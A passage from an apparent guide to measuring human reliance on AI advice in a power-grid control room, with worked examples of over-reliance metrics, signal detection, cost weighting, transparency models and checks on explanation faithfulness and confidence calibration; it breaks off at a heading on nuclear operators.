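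An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it would still be right 80% of the time, so a pass mark of 80% for accuracy would be useless here. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the success rate of blind acceptance the *AI floor* and advises estimating it before using a test item.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to isolate the cases in which the advice could change the decision. Both measures leave out cases where the AI confirms the operator's initial answer, because if the operator then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

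The researchers tested the two metrics with 200 people who had to recognize fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, participants had an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, so they mostly stuck to their own answers whether or not the AI was right. The researchers had selected reviews so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no figures on its performance, so ignoring much of its advice was not unreasonable. Because RAIR and RSR can depend on the AI's error rate in the test, evaluators should report that rate with them.

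Evaluators also need to report RAIR and RSR together. An operator who always ignores the AI has a perfect RSR and an RAIR of zero, and one who always obeys it has the reverse. A change to the display can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

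A much larger comparison suggests that people often resist advice in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of misinformation. When the AI correctly disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The imaginary grid operator disagrees with the AI about as often as these people did, but is twice as likely to accept a correction.

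Published definitions of over-reliance differ, and a developer could choose one that gives a lower figure without misreporting any decisions, so every report should state its formulas. An appendix by Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance as the number of right initial decisions that people change to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the operator's over-reliance is 3 out of 32, or 9%, instead of 55%.

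### Why over-reliance and RSR tell different stories

This operator looks gullible by over-reliance (55%) but fairly independent by RSR (75%). The difference comes from the eight cases in which the operator and the AI made the same mistake. Over-reliance includes them because the operator accepted wrong advice, while RSR excludes them because the operator's own answer was also wrong.

Over-reliance is the better measure for deciding whether the tool is safe to use, because a dangerous switching action overloads line D whether the AI or the operator suggested it first. If the 20 wrong recommendations were all dangerous, this operator would fail the 10% limit from the earlier calculation by a wide margin, regardless of their RSR.

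RSR can stay the same even when safety gets much worse. A less skilled operator might start with the right answer in only 4 of the 20 cases with wrong advice and keep it in 3 of them. The RSR would still be 0.75, but this operator would accept 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

RSR is more useful for finding the cause. The AI misled the first operator in only 3 of the 11 cases. The other 8 need better training, as in the earlier two-step example, or an independent check that does not make the same mistakes. A second person may not be independent enough. Berger and colleagues simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time, because people tended to make the same errors as the AI.

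The AI may still have influenced those eight decisions. An operator working alone might have had doubts, checked again and found the error, but the AI's agreement may have removed the reason to look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. To measure this effect, evaluators could ask comparable operators to review their initial decisions without advice and count how many mistakes they correct.

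RSR is also imprecise because it uses few cases. The operator saw 20 wrong recommendations, but RSR counts only the 12 where the operator started with the right answer. With 9 successes out of 12, the true RSR could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. Evaluators can't fix the number of usable cases in advance, because it depends on how often operators start with the right answer.

### Sensitivity and willingness to reject

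Two operators can accept the same share of wrong advice, one because they may be unable to recognize it and the other because they may have doubts but seldom act on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Peh and colleagues use it for tasks in which people check an AI's work.

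For a control room, it makes sense to treat wrong advice as the signal. Rejecting wrong advice is a *hit*, and rejecting right advice is a *false alarm*. The operator rejected 9 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, a hit rate of 0.45, and 6 of 80 pieces of right advice, a false alarm rate of 0.075.

The theory assumes that each recommendation causes some degree of suspicion and that the operator rejects it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong advice causes more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

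*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For this operator, *z*(0.45) is −0.13 and *z*(0.075) is −1.44, so sensitivity is about 1.31 and the criterion about 0.78. A sensitivity of zero would mean the operator couldn't tell right from wrong advice. The positive criterion means the operator rejects advice only when very suspicious of it. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit. This leaves sensitivity unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion, which matters when comparing studies.

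The remedy depends on which of the two numbers is the problem. Telling operators to be more sceptical lowers the criterion, so they reject more wrong advice and more right advice. It does not help an operator who cannot see the overload on line D. The table lists some plausible responses to each result, but evaluators would have to test whether they work.

| Result | Likely problem | Possible training | Possible display change |
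|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | Operators cannot tell wrong advice from right | Practice on the AI's real mistakes, with feedback | Show the effect on other lines and the age of the data |
| Criterion too high | Operators reject too seldom | Explain what each kind of error costs | Make rejecting as quick as accepting |
| Criterion too low | Operators reject too readily | Review good advice that they turned down | Remove needless warnings |
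| Low RAIR | Operators cling to wrong answers | Practice cases in which the AI finds better actions | Simulate both plans side by side |
| Low RSR | Operators give up right answers | Have operators explain why they are changing their minds | Keep their original plan on the screen |
| Many shared errors | Operators and the AI misjudge the same situations | Teach those grid problems directly | Add an independent simulator check |

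In the 32 cases where the operator and the AI initially disagreed, the hit rate is 0.75 and the false alarm rate is 0.30. Sensitivity for these cases is 1.20, about the same as before, but the criterion is −0.08, almost neutral. This operator weighs the two answers fairly evenly when they conflict. The apparent reluctance to reject advice comes mostly from cases in which the operator already agreed with it, so a general instruction to challenge the AI more often might not address the problem.

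The calculation needs a correction when an operator rejects all or none of the wrong advice, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 1 or 0. A common method adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. Twenty rejections out of 20 then become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. With only 20 wrong recommendations, both *d′* and *c* are still rough estimates after this correction.

### Weighting errors by their cost

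Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The cost is then:

*cost = 5 × wrong advice accepted + right advice rejected*

| Strategy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's decisions | 11 | 6 | 61 |
| Accepting everything | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |

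The operator does better than a rule of always accepting or always rejecting the AI's advice. Always rejecting it would also cause smaller losses than always accepting it, even though the AI is right 80% of the time. The two rules would cause equal losses if accepting wrong advice caused four times the loss of rejecting right advice.

Signal detection theory can also give the best criterion for these costs:

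*c = ln[(right advice × cost of rejecting it) / (wrong advice × cost of accepting it)] / d′*

With 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations and a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the criterion is ln(80/100) divided by 1.31, or about −0.17. At that criterion, an operator with the same sensitivity would accept about 4 wrong recommendations and reject about 25 right ones. The cost would fall from 61 to about 45, but final accuracy would also fall, from 83% to 71%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the operator had become worse.

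The operator's actual criterion of 0.78 would be best if accepting wrong advice were only about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A supervisor could use this figure to discuss whether operators know how much harm each error does. But asking them to reject 25 of every 80 good recommendations may not be realistic, since they would soon tire of the tool. Improving sensitivity would be better, if possible. Raising it from 1.31 to 2.0 with the same criterion would lower the harm-weighted error total to about 44 and raise accuracy to about 89%.

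Weighting errors by their harm can also reverse the ranking of two procedures. The tie-breaking procedure of Berger and colleagues was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. In 100 cases, it would prevent about eight needless rejections and cause almost three more acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the tie-breaking procedure would do more harm overall despite being more accurate.

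### Relying too little or choosing the wrong cases

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition combines two separate tasks. People have to know how likely the AI is to be right compared with themselves, and work out which answer is better in each case.

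Confusing these tasks can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers may conclude that people relied on the AI too little. But most of the mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

The usual definition of over-reliance also judges decisions in hindsight. Suppose that on one type of case the AI is right 90% of the time and the operator 60%, and nothing on the screen shows when the AI is wrong. The operator should follow the AI every time. One decision in ten will be wrong and count as over-reliance, although the operator could not have chosen better.

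Guo and colleagues instead define the level of reliance as the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For the grid operator this is 17 out of 32, or 53%. They compare it with the choices of an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows the operator's initial decision, the AI's advice and the facts of the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off. The comparison uses four levels of performance:

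| Level | Right decisions | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | Always follow whichever is better overall, in this case the AI |
| Observed | 83 | The operator's final decisions |
| Best at the same level of reliance | 89 | Follow the AI in 17 disagreements, all of them cases in which it is right |
| Best possible | 92 | Resolve all 32 disagreements correctly |

The best possible score is 92 because the rational decision-maker has to choose between the operator's answer and the AI's, and both are wrong in eight cases. The gap between the baseline and the best score is 12 decisions. Guo and colleagues use that gap as the unit for two losses:

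*reliance loss = (best possible − best at the same reliance) / (best possible − baseline)*

*discrimination loss = (best at the same reliance − observed) / (best possible − baseline)*

The operator's reliance loss is 3/12 (0.25) and the discrimination loss is 6/12 (0.50). Most of the shortfall therefore comes from following the AI in the wrong cases rather than from following it too often or too seldom.

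The rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of the 32 disagreements, or 62.5%, so by this definition the operator under-relies on the AI. By the usual definition, the same operator accepts 55% of wrong advice and seriously over-relies on it. Both findings are true. The number of accepted errors determines whether the control room can tolerate the risk, while the two losses show that telling this operator to follow the AI less often would be the wrong way to reduce that risk.

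The framework can score decisions by cost instead of by the number of right answers, which can change the diagnosis. At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the better simple rule is for the operator to keep every initial decision. This would cost 60, slightly less than the 61 with the AI's advice. The reliance loss falls to 0.15 and the discrimination loss rises to 0.90.

The best possible score may be unattainable, because it assumes that someone could tell from the facts of each case whether the operator or the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases. Suppose the operator and the AI disagree 18 times in calm weather, when the AI is right 15 times, and 14 times in storms, when it is right only 5 times. Someone who knew only the weather would do best to follow the AI in calm weather and the operator in storms. This person would make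 84 right decisions, only one more than the operator did. If nothing else on the screen helps the operator tell the cases apart, more operator training won't add much, and the developer has to supply better information.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led them to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting both the AI and the participants, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people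 could improve on the AI. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The framework allows only a choice between the operator's answer and the AI's, but an operator in a control room may combine the two or come up with a different one. It also doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or misjudging oneself. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

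### The evidence from 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, out of 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by observing behaviour. Ten used over-reliance and under-reliance in the usual sense, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on each decision was beneficial or harmful. Sixteen of the 22 reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis consider somewhat neglected. A control room that also failed to measure under-reliance could easily approve a tool whose good advice operators ignore.

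Raees and Papangelis count seven studies where attempts to improve reliance had positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Methods that made people think harder before accepting advice, or gave them a second opinion, were among the more successful. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect in the study that tried it. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI made reliance worse.

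These results are weak evidence about how trained operators would behave. Twenty of the studies used lay participants, and their tasks included solving mazes, classifying birds and judging film reviews. Seven studies simulated the AI. Most studies also looked at one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes after months of use. An evaluator can use the metrics and try the more promising interventions, but should not use a typical RAIR or RSR from these studies as a pass mark.

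### Advice without one right answer

Grid operators often choose between several defensible actions, some cheaper and some safer. Evaluators can still measure over-reliance if experts have agreed beforehand which actions are unacceptable. Among the acceptable actions, evaluators can compare the quality of the operator's decisions before and after seeing the AI's advice, without calling either one wrong. If an operator drops a €30,000 plan for the AI's equally safe €18,000 plan, following the advice has saved €12,000. If, in another case, the operator drops a €15,000 plan for an equally safe one that costs €19,000, following the advice has wasted €4,000. The average over many cases shows whether operators follow the AI when its plan is better.

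Some advice is a quantity. *Weight of advice* measures how far a person moves towards it:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|*

If an operator plans to cut a power station's output by 40 megawatts, the AI suggests 60 and the operator settles on 55, the operator has moved 15 of the 20 megawatts towards the advice. The weight is therefore 15/20, or 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) The weight does not show whether the operator should have changed the plan. If a cut of 45 megawatts was enough, the original plan was 5 megawatts too small, and the advice led the operator to cut 10 megawatts too much.

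Operators can also postpone a decision, for example to call a neighbouring control centre or wait for a new measurement, although waiting may be the most dangerous choice in an emergency. A log with only "accept" and "reject" would miss these delays. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgment when nothing was at stake. Their accuracy fell by about 18 points, while their confidence rose by 46 points on a scale of 100. An evaluation should therefore record requests for more information as a separate response and check whether they become rarer with the AI.

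### Ranked options and several advisers

When there are more than two options, an operator can reject wrong advice and still make a wrong decision. For example, an operator might reject 14 of 20 dangerous recommendations but choose another dangerous action in five of those 14 cases. The hit rate would be 70%, but the operator would have chosen a safe action in only nine of the 20 cases, or 45%. Evaluators should report both figures.

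RAIR and RSR need new definitions for ranked lists. An equivalent of RAIR would measure how often operators end up with an acceptable plan when their initial plan was unacceptable and the list contained an acceptable one. An equivalent of RSR would measure how often operators keep an acceptable plan when their initial plan was acceptable and the AI's top choice was not. To measure the influence of the ranking itself, evaluators can show the same dangerous plan in different positions to comparable groups of operators. If 6 out of 40 operators choose the plan when it is listed first and 2 out of 40 choose it when it is listed third, listing it first rather than third raised its share by 10 percentage points.

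Some control rooms may use several AI tools that disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) adapted the reliance metrics to this situation by treating the majority recommendation as the advice. This simple method could hide a dangerous pattern. If two tools share an outdated breaker position and the third has the correct one, an operator who follows the majority makes the wrong decision. Evaluators should log each tool's advice and include scenarios in which only the minority is right.

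### Language model output with several claims

An assistant based on a language model may answer with a page of text instead of a single recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement and switch rates do not work for such answers. The text may be partly right, and a user may accept one claim but doubt another, or agree with the argument but not follow the recommendation. The paper suggests measuring whether users accept individual components, how much they edit the text and whether they verify it.

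In a hypothetical evaluation of an assistant that assesses requests to take equipment out of service, like the one in the Californian pilot, evaluators collect 20 assessments with ten claims each. Of the 200 claims, 180 are true and 20 are false. An operator corrects 12 of the false claims (a hit rate of 60%) and wrongly changes 9 of the true ones (a false alarm rate of 5%).

These averages give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong breaker position. Suppose only four of the false claims would make the requested outage dangerous, and the operator accepted three of them. That matters far more than the overall hit rate. Before the test, experts should mark the claims that the decision depends on, and evaluators should report results for those claims separately.

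Claims in the same text are not independent trials either, so the 200 claims give much less information than 200 separate recommendations would. Peh and colleagues recommend treating test questions about the same case as a single unit, and the same reasoning applies to claims in one assessment.

Breaking advice into parts for the operator, rather than for scoring, may not help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw separate components of the AI's advice overrode wrong advice measurably less often than those who saw a single combined recommendation. Adding explanations made little difference: participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

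Records of whether operators check the assistant's claims can reveal risks that acceptance rates miss. If the assistant cites a procedure, the software can log whether the operator opened it before approving the outage. An operator who accepted ten true claims without opening any source made no error, but would probably have accepted a false one too. Opening a source does not prove that the operator read it, so evaluators should plant some claims that the cited procedure contradicts.

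Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome. By their definition, people over-rely if they rely on the model and fail to achieve what they wanted. This may work for code that either runs or doesn't. On a power grid, where most bad decisions have no visible consequences, it would classify many cases of relying on bad advice as appropriate. To catch these cases, evaluators would have to simulate what would have happened if another line had failed.

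Conversations make it harder to find when the AI influenced the operator. An operator may ask five questions and reach a plan gradually, with no recommendation to accept or reject. Evaluators can ask for the operator's plan before the first question and again after each answer, then check which answer introduced a dangerous step. If the AI's first reply mentions only switching actions and the operator stops considering the power station, the harmful influence began before the AI recommended anything.

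## Measuring whether operators understand the AI

Operators can pass a reliance test without understanding the AI, and they can understand it without making better decisions. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately what the system discloses, what the operator understands and whether the operator's decisions improve as a result. Suppose the switching assistant has used a breaker position that is 20 minutes old. Its display may show the age of the data. The operator may realize from this that the advice could be wrong, and may then phone the substation before accepting it. Evaluators can inspect the display to check disclosure and ask the operator questions to check understanding. They can use the reliance measures above to check whether decisions improve.

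A new explanation panel changes only what the system discloses. Operators may ignore it, misread it, or understand it but have no time left to act.

Disclosing too little can have serious consequences. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight crew manual did not mention software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand until the aircraft crashed. But Skraaning and colleagues also point out that too much information about automation can overload operators, and that a car's stability control saves thousands of lives a year by correcting skids without telling the driver.

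### Specifying what the system discloses

The *situation awareness-based agent transparency* (SAT) model is the most prominent way to specify what a display should show. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) describe it as a way to support people's awareness when they work in teams with software agents. The model's three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The table applies these levels to the switching assistant and adds a question that could test whether the operator has taken in the information.

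| Level | What the display discloses | Example | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the AI is doing and what it is trying to achieve | It proposes new connections at a substation to relieve line B | Which line is the AI trying to relieve? |
| 2 | Why | Losing line A would push line B to 118% of its limit once the wind picks up | Which possible failure led to this advice? |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Line B would reach 92%, or up to 99% in stronger wind | How high could the load on line B go? |

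Evaluators can check what the display discloses without involving operators. If all 50 logged recommendations show the predicted load but only 38 show its range of uncertainty, the disclosure rate is 100% for the load and 76% for the uncertainty. Evaluators also need to check that the displayed values match the AI's own records and appeared before the operator had to decide.

The SAT model works better as a checklist than as a theory of what helps operators. Skraaning and colleagues judged in 2020 that it was too early to accept the model as validated. Researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different experiments, so "level 3" meant different things on different displays. Performance only sometimes improved at higher levels, and the effects on situation awareness were few and weak.

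The model may also leave out information that operators need when the AI fails. Zou and Borst (2025) note in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* that the model does not explicitly cover how the software arrives at a decision. One alternative is to disclose information from each stage of the AI's work. For a ship's collision avoidance system, van de Merwe (2023) lists in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risks, its planned actions and their execution. A display organized this way could help a grid operator see that the switching assistant had reasoned correctly from an outdated breaker position.

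IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, bases its approach on who needs to understand the system. The draft that Skraaning and colleagues described aimed to set separate measurable, testable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. This is useful for procurement because an operator with five minutes to act needs different information than an investigator with five months. But a utility that buys a tool with a high rating for users still has to find out whether its own operators understand it.

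### Predicting the AI's next recommendation

An operator who understands the AI should be able to predict what it will recommend. In a prediction test, the operator sees the state of the grid and picks the action they expect the AI to recommend, before the advice appears. Evaluators also need to know which action the operator would choose alone, because people can predict an AI quite well by assuming it will do what they would do.

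Suppose an operator correctly predicts 16 of an AI's 20 recommendations. This score alone doesn't show that the operator knows the AI well. The operator's own preferred action matches the AI's in 14 of the 20 cases, so they could have scored 14 with no knowledge of the AI by always predicting their own preference. The table shows two ways to reach a score of 16.

| Who predicts | Right when the AI shares the operator's preference (14 cases) | Right when it does not (6 cases) | Total |
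|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always predicts their own preference | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Operator 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Operator 2 | 11 | 5 | 16 |

Operator 1 shows little knowledge of the AI. Operator 2 predicts most of the cases in which the AI disagrees with their own judgment, but also predicts some disagreements that do not occur. The total does not show this difference between the operators, so evaluators should report results separately for cases where the AI and the operator agree and cases where they disagree.

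Six cases are too few to tell much about either operator. An operator who gets 2 of 6 right could have a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. A better test would use mostly cases in which operators tend to disagree with the AI. Evaluators can find these cases from the initial decisions in an earlier two-step test. Operators who have just stated their own preference may repeat it as their prediction, so half of the operators could make the prediction first.

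### Predicting where the AI will fail

An operator might predict all of the AI's recommendations correctly and still not know which ones are wrong. Evaluators can test this separately by showing operators situations without the AI's advice and asking where the AI is likely to make a mistake.

An operator might review 20 situations, in ten of which the AI gives wrong advice. If the operator marks eight of those ten as risky, along with three of the ten in which the AI is right, the hit rate is 0.8 and the false alarm rate is 0.3. The formula from signal detection theory then gives a sensitivity of about 1.4. An operator who marked eight situations in each group would have a sensitivity of zero, despite also marking 80% of the failures.

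Unlike a test of whether operators reject planted errors, this one gives them no recommendation to check, so they have to rely on knowing the tool's limits, for example that it has never encountered two substations out of service at once. That knowledge helps operators decide which recommendations to check by phone when they can't check them all. It has to be more precise than an estimate of the AI's success rate in storms. To detect operators who have only learned to mark every storm case as risky, evaluators can include storm cases in which the AI is right.

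Some failures give no warning. For example, a corrupted breaker position reading may look the same as a correct one, so it makes no sense to penalize the operator for not predicting that error.

### Questions during a frozen simulation

Prediction tests work best with short, separate cases. To find out what operators understand during a busy shift, evaluators can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze the simulation at moments the operator cannot anticipate, hide the screens and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's log.

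In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator handled four simulated tasks at once in four ten-minute sessions, and software took over some tasks when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. In two sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the software would step in. The software sometimes let the aviators decide whether to hand over a task and sometimes took it over without asking.

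The panel did not help comprehension. When the software took over tasks by itself, comprehension averaged 0.57 with the panel and 0.70 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When aviators made the choice, the averages were 0.82 and 0.85. Being asked to decide apparently kept them better informed than the panel did. The panel's effect on projection is unclear, because Vogl and colleagues' summary reports higher projection scores without the panel, but their table of averages shows lower ones.

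The meaning of such a score depends on the questions. One comprehension question, "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?", tests awareness of the automation. A projection question about how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt has little to do with understanding the automation. For the switching assistant, evaluators should score questions about the AI separately from questions about the grid, because an operator absorbed in an explanation might answer the questions about the AI perfectly and lose track of line D.

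Freezing interrupts the work, and operators who have learned which questions to expect may start memorizing the answers. Because the screens are hidden, it also tests memory, whereas operators on shift can look things up. Evaluators could leave the screens on in some trials and measure how long operators take to find the right answer.

Self-ratings avoid these problems, but Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) suggest that one self-rating scale, SART, may reflect people's confidence in their own situation awareness more than the awareness itself. Their review of 17 experiments on transparency, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, includes one that measured situation awareness with both SART and SAGAT. Only SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency.

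### Explaining a past recommendation

Evaluators can also show an operator a recommendation from the previous week and ask why the AI made it. Two experts then compare the answer with the factors that determined the recommendation. An operator can do well on this test by repeating the explanation on the screen without understanding it.

Questions about changed circumstances are harder to answer by repeating what the AI said. For example, evaluators could ask whether the AI would still have recommended the switching action if line C had been out for repair, then check the answer by running the AI again without line C. An operator who guesses on ten such yes-or-no questions will get five right on average, and has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more.

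How much an operator should be able to explain depends on the system. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish *full comprehension* of how automation works from *attainable comprehension*, in which operators can develop a simplified rationale for an otherwise opaque system's decisions. Attainable comprehension is a more sensible standard for an AI based on a large neural network. For example, a grid operator needs to know that the advice depends on the wind forecast and the state of line C, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

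### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Asking operators whether an explanation was clear, complete and useful is much quicker than testing their understanding. Their answers can reveal confusing wording or a panel they do not want to open. But the answers do not show that operators understood the AI, because people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misread.

Operators' ratings of how well they understand an AI may partly measure how much they agree with it. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, asked air traffic controllers to rate the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" from 1 to 6. In two of the conditions, controllers who preferred to keep aircraft about as far apart as the AI did gave significantly higher ratings than controllers with other preferences. They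 may have understood the AI better, or they may have found its advice easy to understand because they would have done much the same.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what determined the AI's output. Operators who correctly understand an unfaithful explanation will be wrong about the AI, so evaluators should check faithfulness before testing operators' understanding.

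Many tools explain a decision by ranking the inputs that influenced it. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, describe a deletion test for such rankings. They replace the most important input with other values from the training data and measure how far the AI's probability for its original answer falls. They repeat this with the top two inputs, and so on up to five, and average the results:

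*faithfulness score = average drop in probability after replacing the top 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 inputs*

Suppose the switching assistant gives its recommended action a probability of 0.90. Replacing the top input lowers this to 0.70, and replacing the top two, three, four and five lowers it to 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40. The drops are 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.50, and their average gives a score of 0.40. This score means little without a comparison, so evaluators should repeat the test with randomly chosen inputs. If these also produce a score of about 0.40, the ranking has not identified the inputs that most affect the model's output.

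The replacements can create situations that would never occur, such as strong wind with idle wind farms, and the AI's response to them may not be informative. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by using only values that are valid for each input. Evaluators of a grid tool could also replace related inputs together.

When the AI explains its advice in words, evaluators can test the explanation by changing the input it cites and running the AI again. If the AI cites rising wind but recommends the same action when the forecast is calm, the wind may not have been the reason. One such result doesn't prove that it wasn't, because the wind and another factor may each have been enough to produce the advice. But if the advice stays the same in 40 out of 50 such tests, operators should not base decisions on the stated reasons.

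A conversational assistant adds another possible source of error. In the system by Nguyen and colleagues, separate methods analyse the AI's decision and a language model turns the results into sentences. Those sentences could misstate the analysis even if the analysis describes the AI accurately. Evaluators therefore have to check the analysis against the AI's behaviour and the sentences against the analysis.

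### Testing whether an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

Even a faithful explanation can lead operators to accept advice that they would otherwise have questioned. To find out, evaluators can give comparable groups of operators the same right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations. The results might look like this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
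| Right advice accepted | 80% | 89% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20% | 33% |

The explanations made operators more willing to accept the AI's advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong, since sensitivity is about 1.7 in both groups. A developer could truthfully report that explanations reduced needless rejections by almost half. But if the AI makes ten dangerous recommendations a year, operators who see explanations would accept 3.3 of them instead of two.

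A third group could receive an uninformative explanation, such as "The AI compared the available actions and chose the best one." If this raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, operators are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Experiments have found both benefits and harm from giving people more information about an AI's reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two earlier experiments in which this information helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the AI. In another experiment, people given more information rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from the right advice.

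### Checking displayed confidence

Many tools show how sure the AI is of a recommendation. Evaluators can check this confidence by grouping recommendations by the level displayed and counting how many in each group were right. If 75 of 100 recommendations marked 90% sure were right, the displayed confidence is 15 percentage points above the measured accuracy. With 100 cases, the true accuracy is probably between about 65% and 83%, so the displayed confidence is almost certainly at least seven points too high.

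As with operators' own estimates of the AI's success rate, an overall average can conceal the problem:

| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual success rate | Overstatement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | +15 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −15 |
| All | 200 | 143 | 71.5% | +4.5 |

Displayed confidence averages 76%, close to the overall success rate, but operators would trust the "90%" recommendations too much and the "50%" ones too little. Averaging the absolute errors, weighted by group size, gives 10.5 points, a better summary than 4.5.

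The same goes for pooling calm weather and storms. The 100 recommendations marked 90% might include 60 in calm weather, of which 57 were right, and 40 in storms, of which only 18 were right. The display would understate the AI's reliability by 5 points in calm weather and overstate it by 45 points in storms.

A confidence display can match the AI's success rate and still not help an operator decide which recommendations to check. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time could show "80%" beside every recommendation. The display also has to make clear what the percentage refers to. "90% sure" could mean that the action will probably relieve line B or that it is probably the best one available, and an operator in a hurry could confuse the figure with a predicted load of 92% shown beside it.

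Even accurate confidence figures may not improve operators' decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each made 200 choices between unmanned vehicles for a mission, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. For about half of them, the AI marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students relied less on advice with the lower rating, so they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, with no overall gain. In the same study, showing how the AI had calculated its advice and what it predicted would happen made decisions faster and more accurate.

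In an earlier study of airline icing that the paper cites, pilots who saw the AI's current confidence were less prone to automation bias. But many always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Evaluators should therefore look at decisions separately for each level of displayed confidence.

### Nuclear operators

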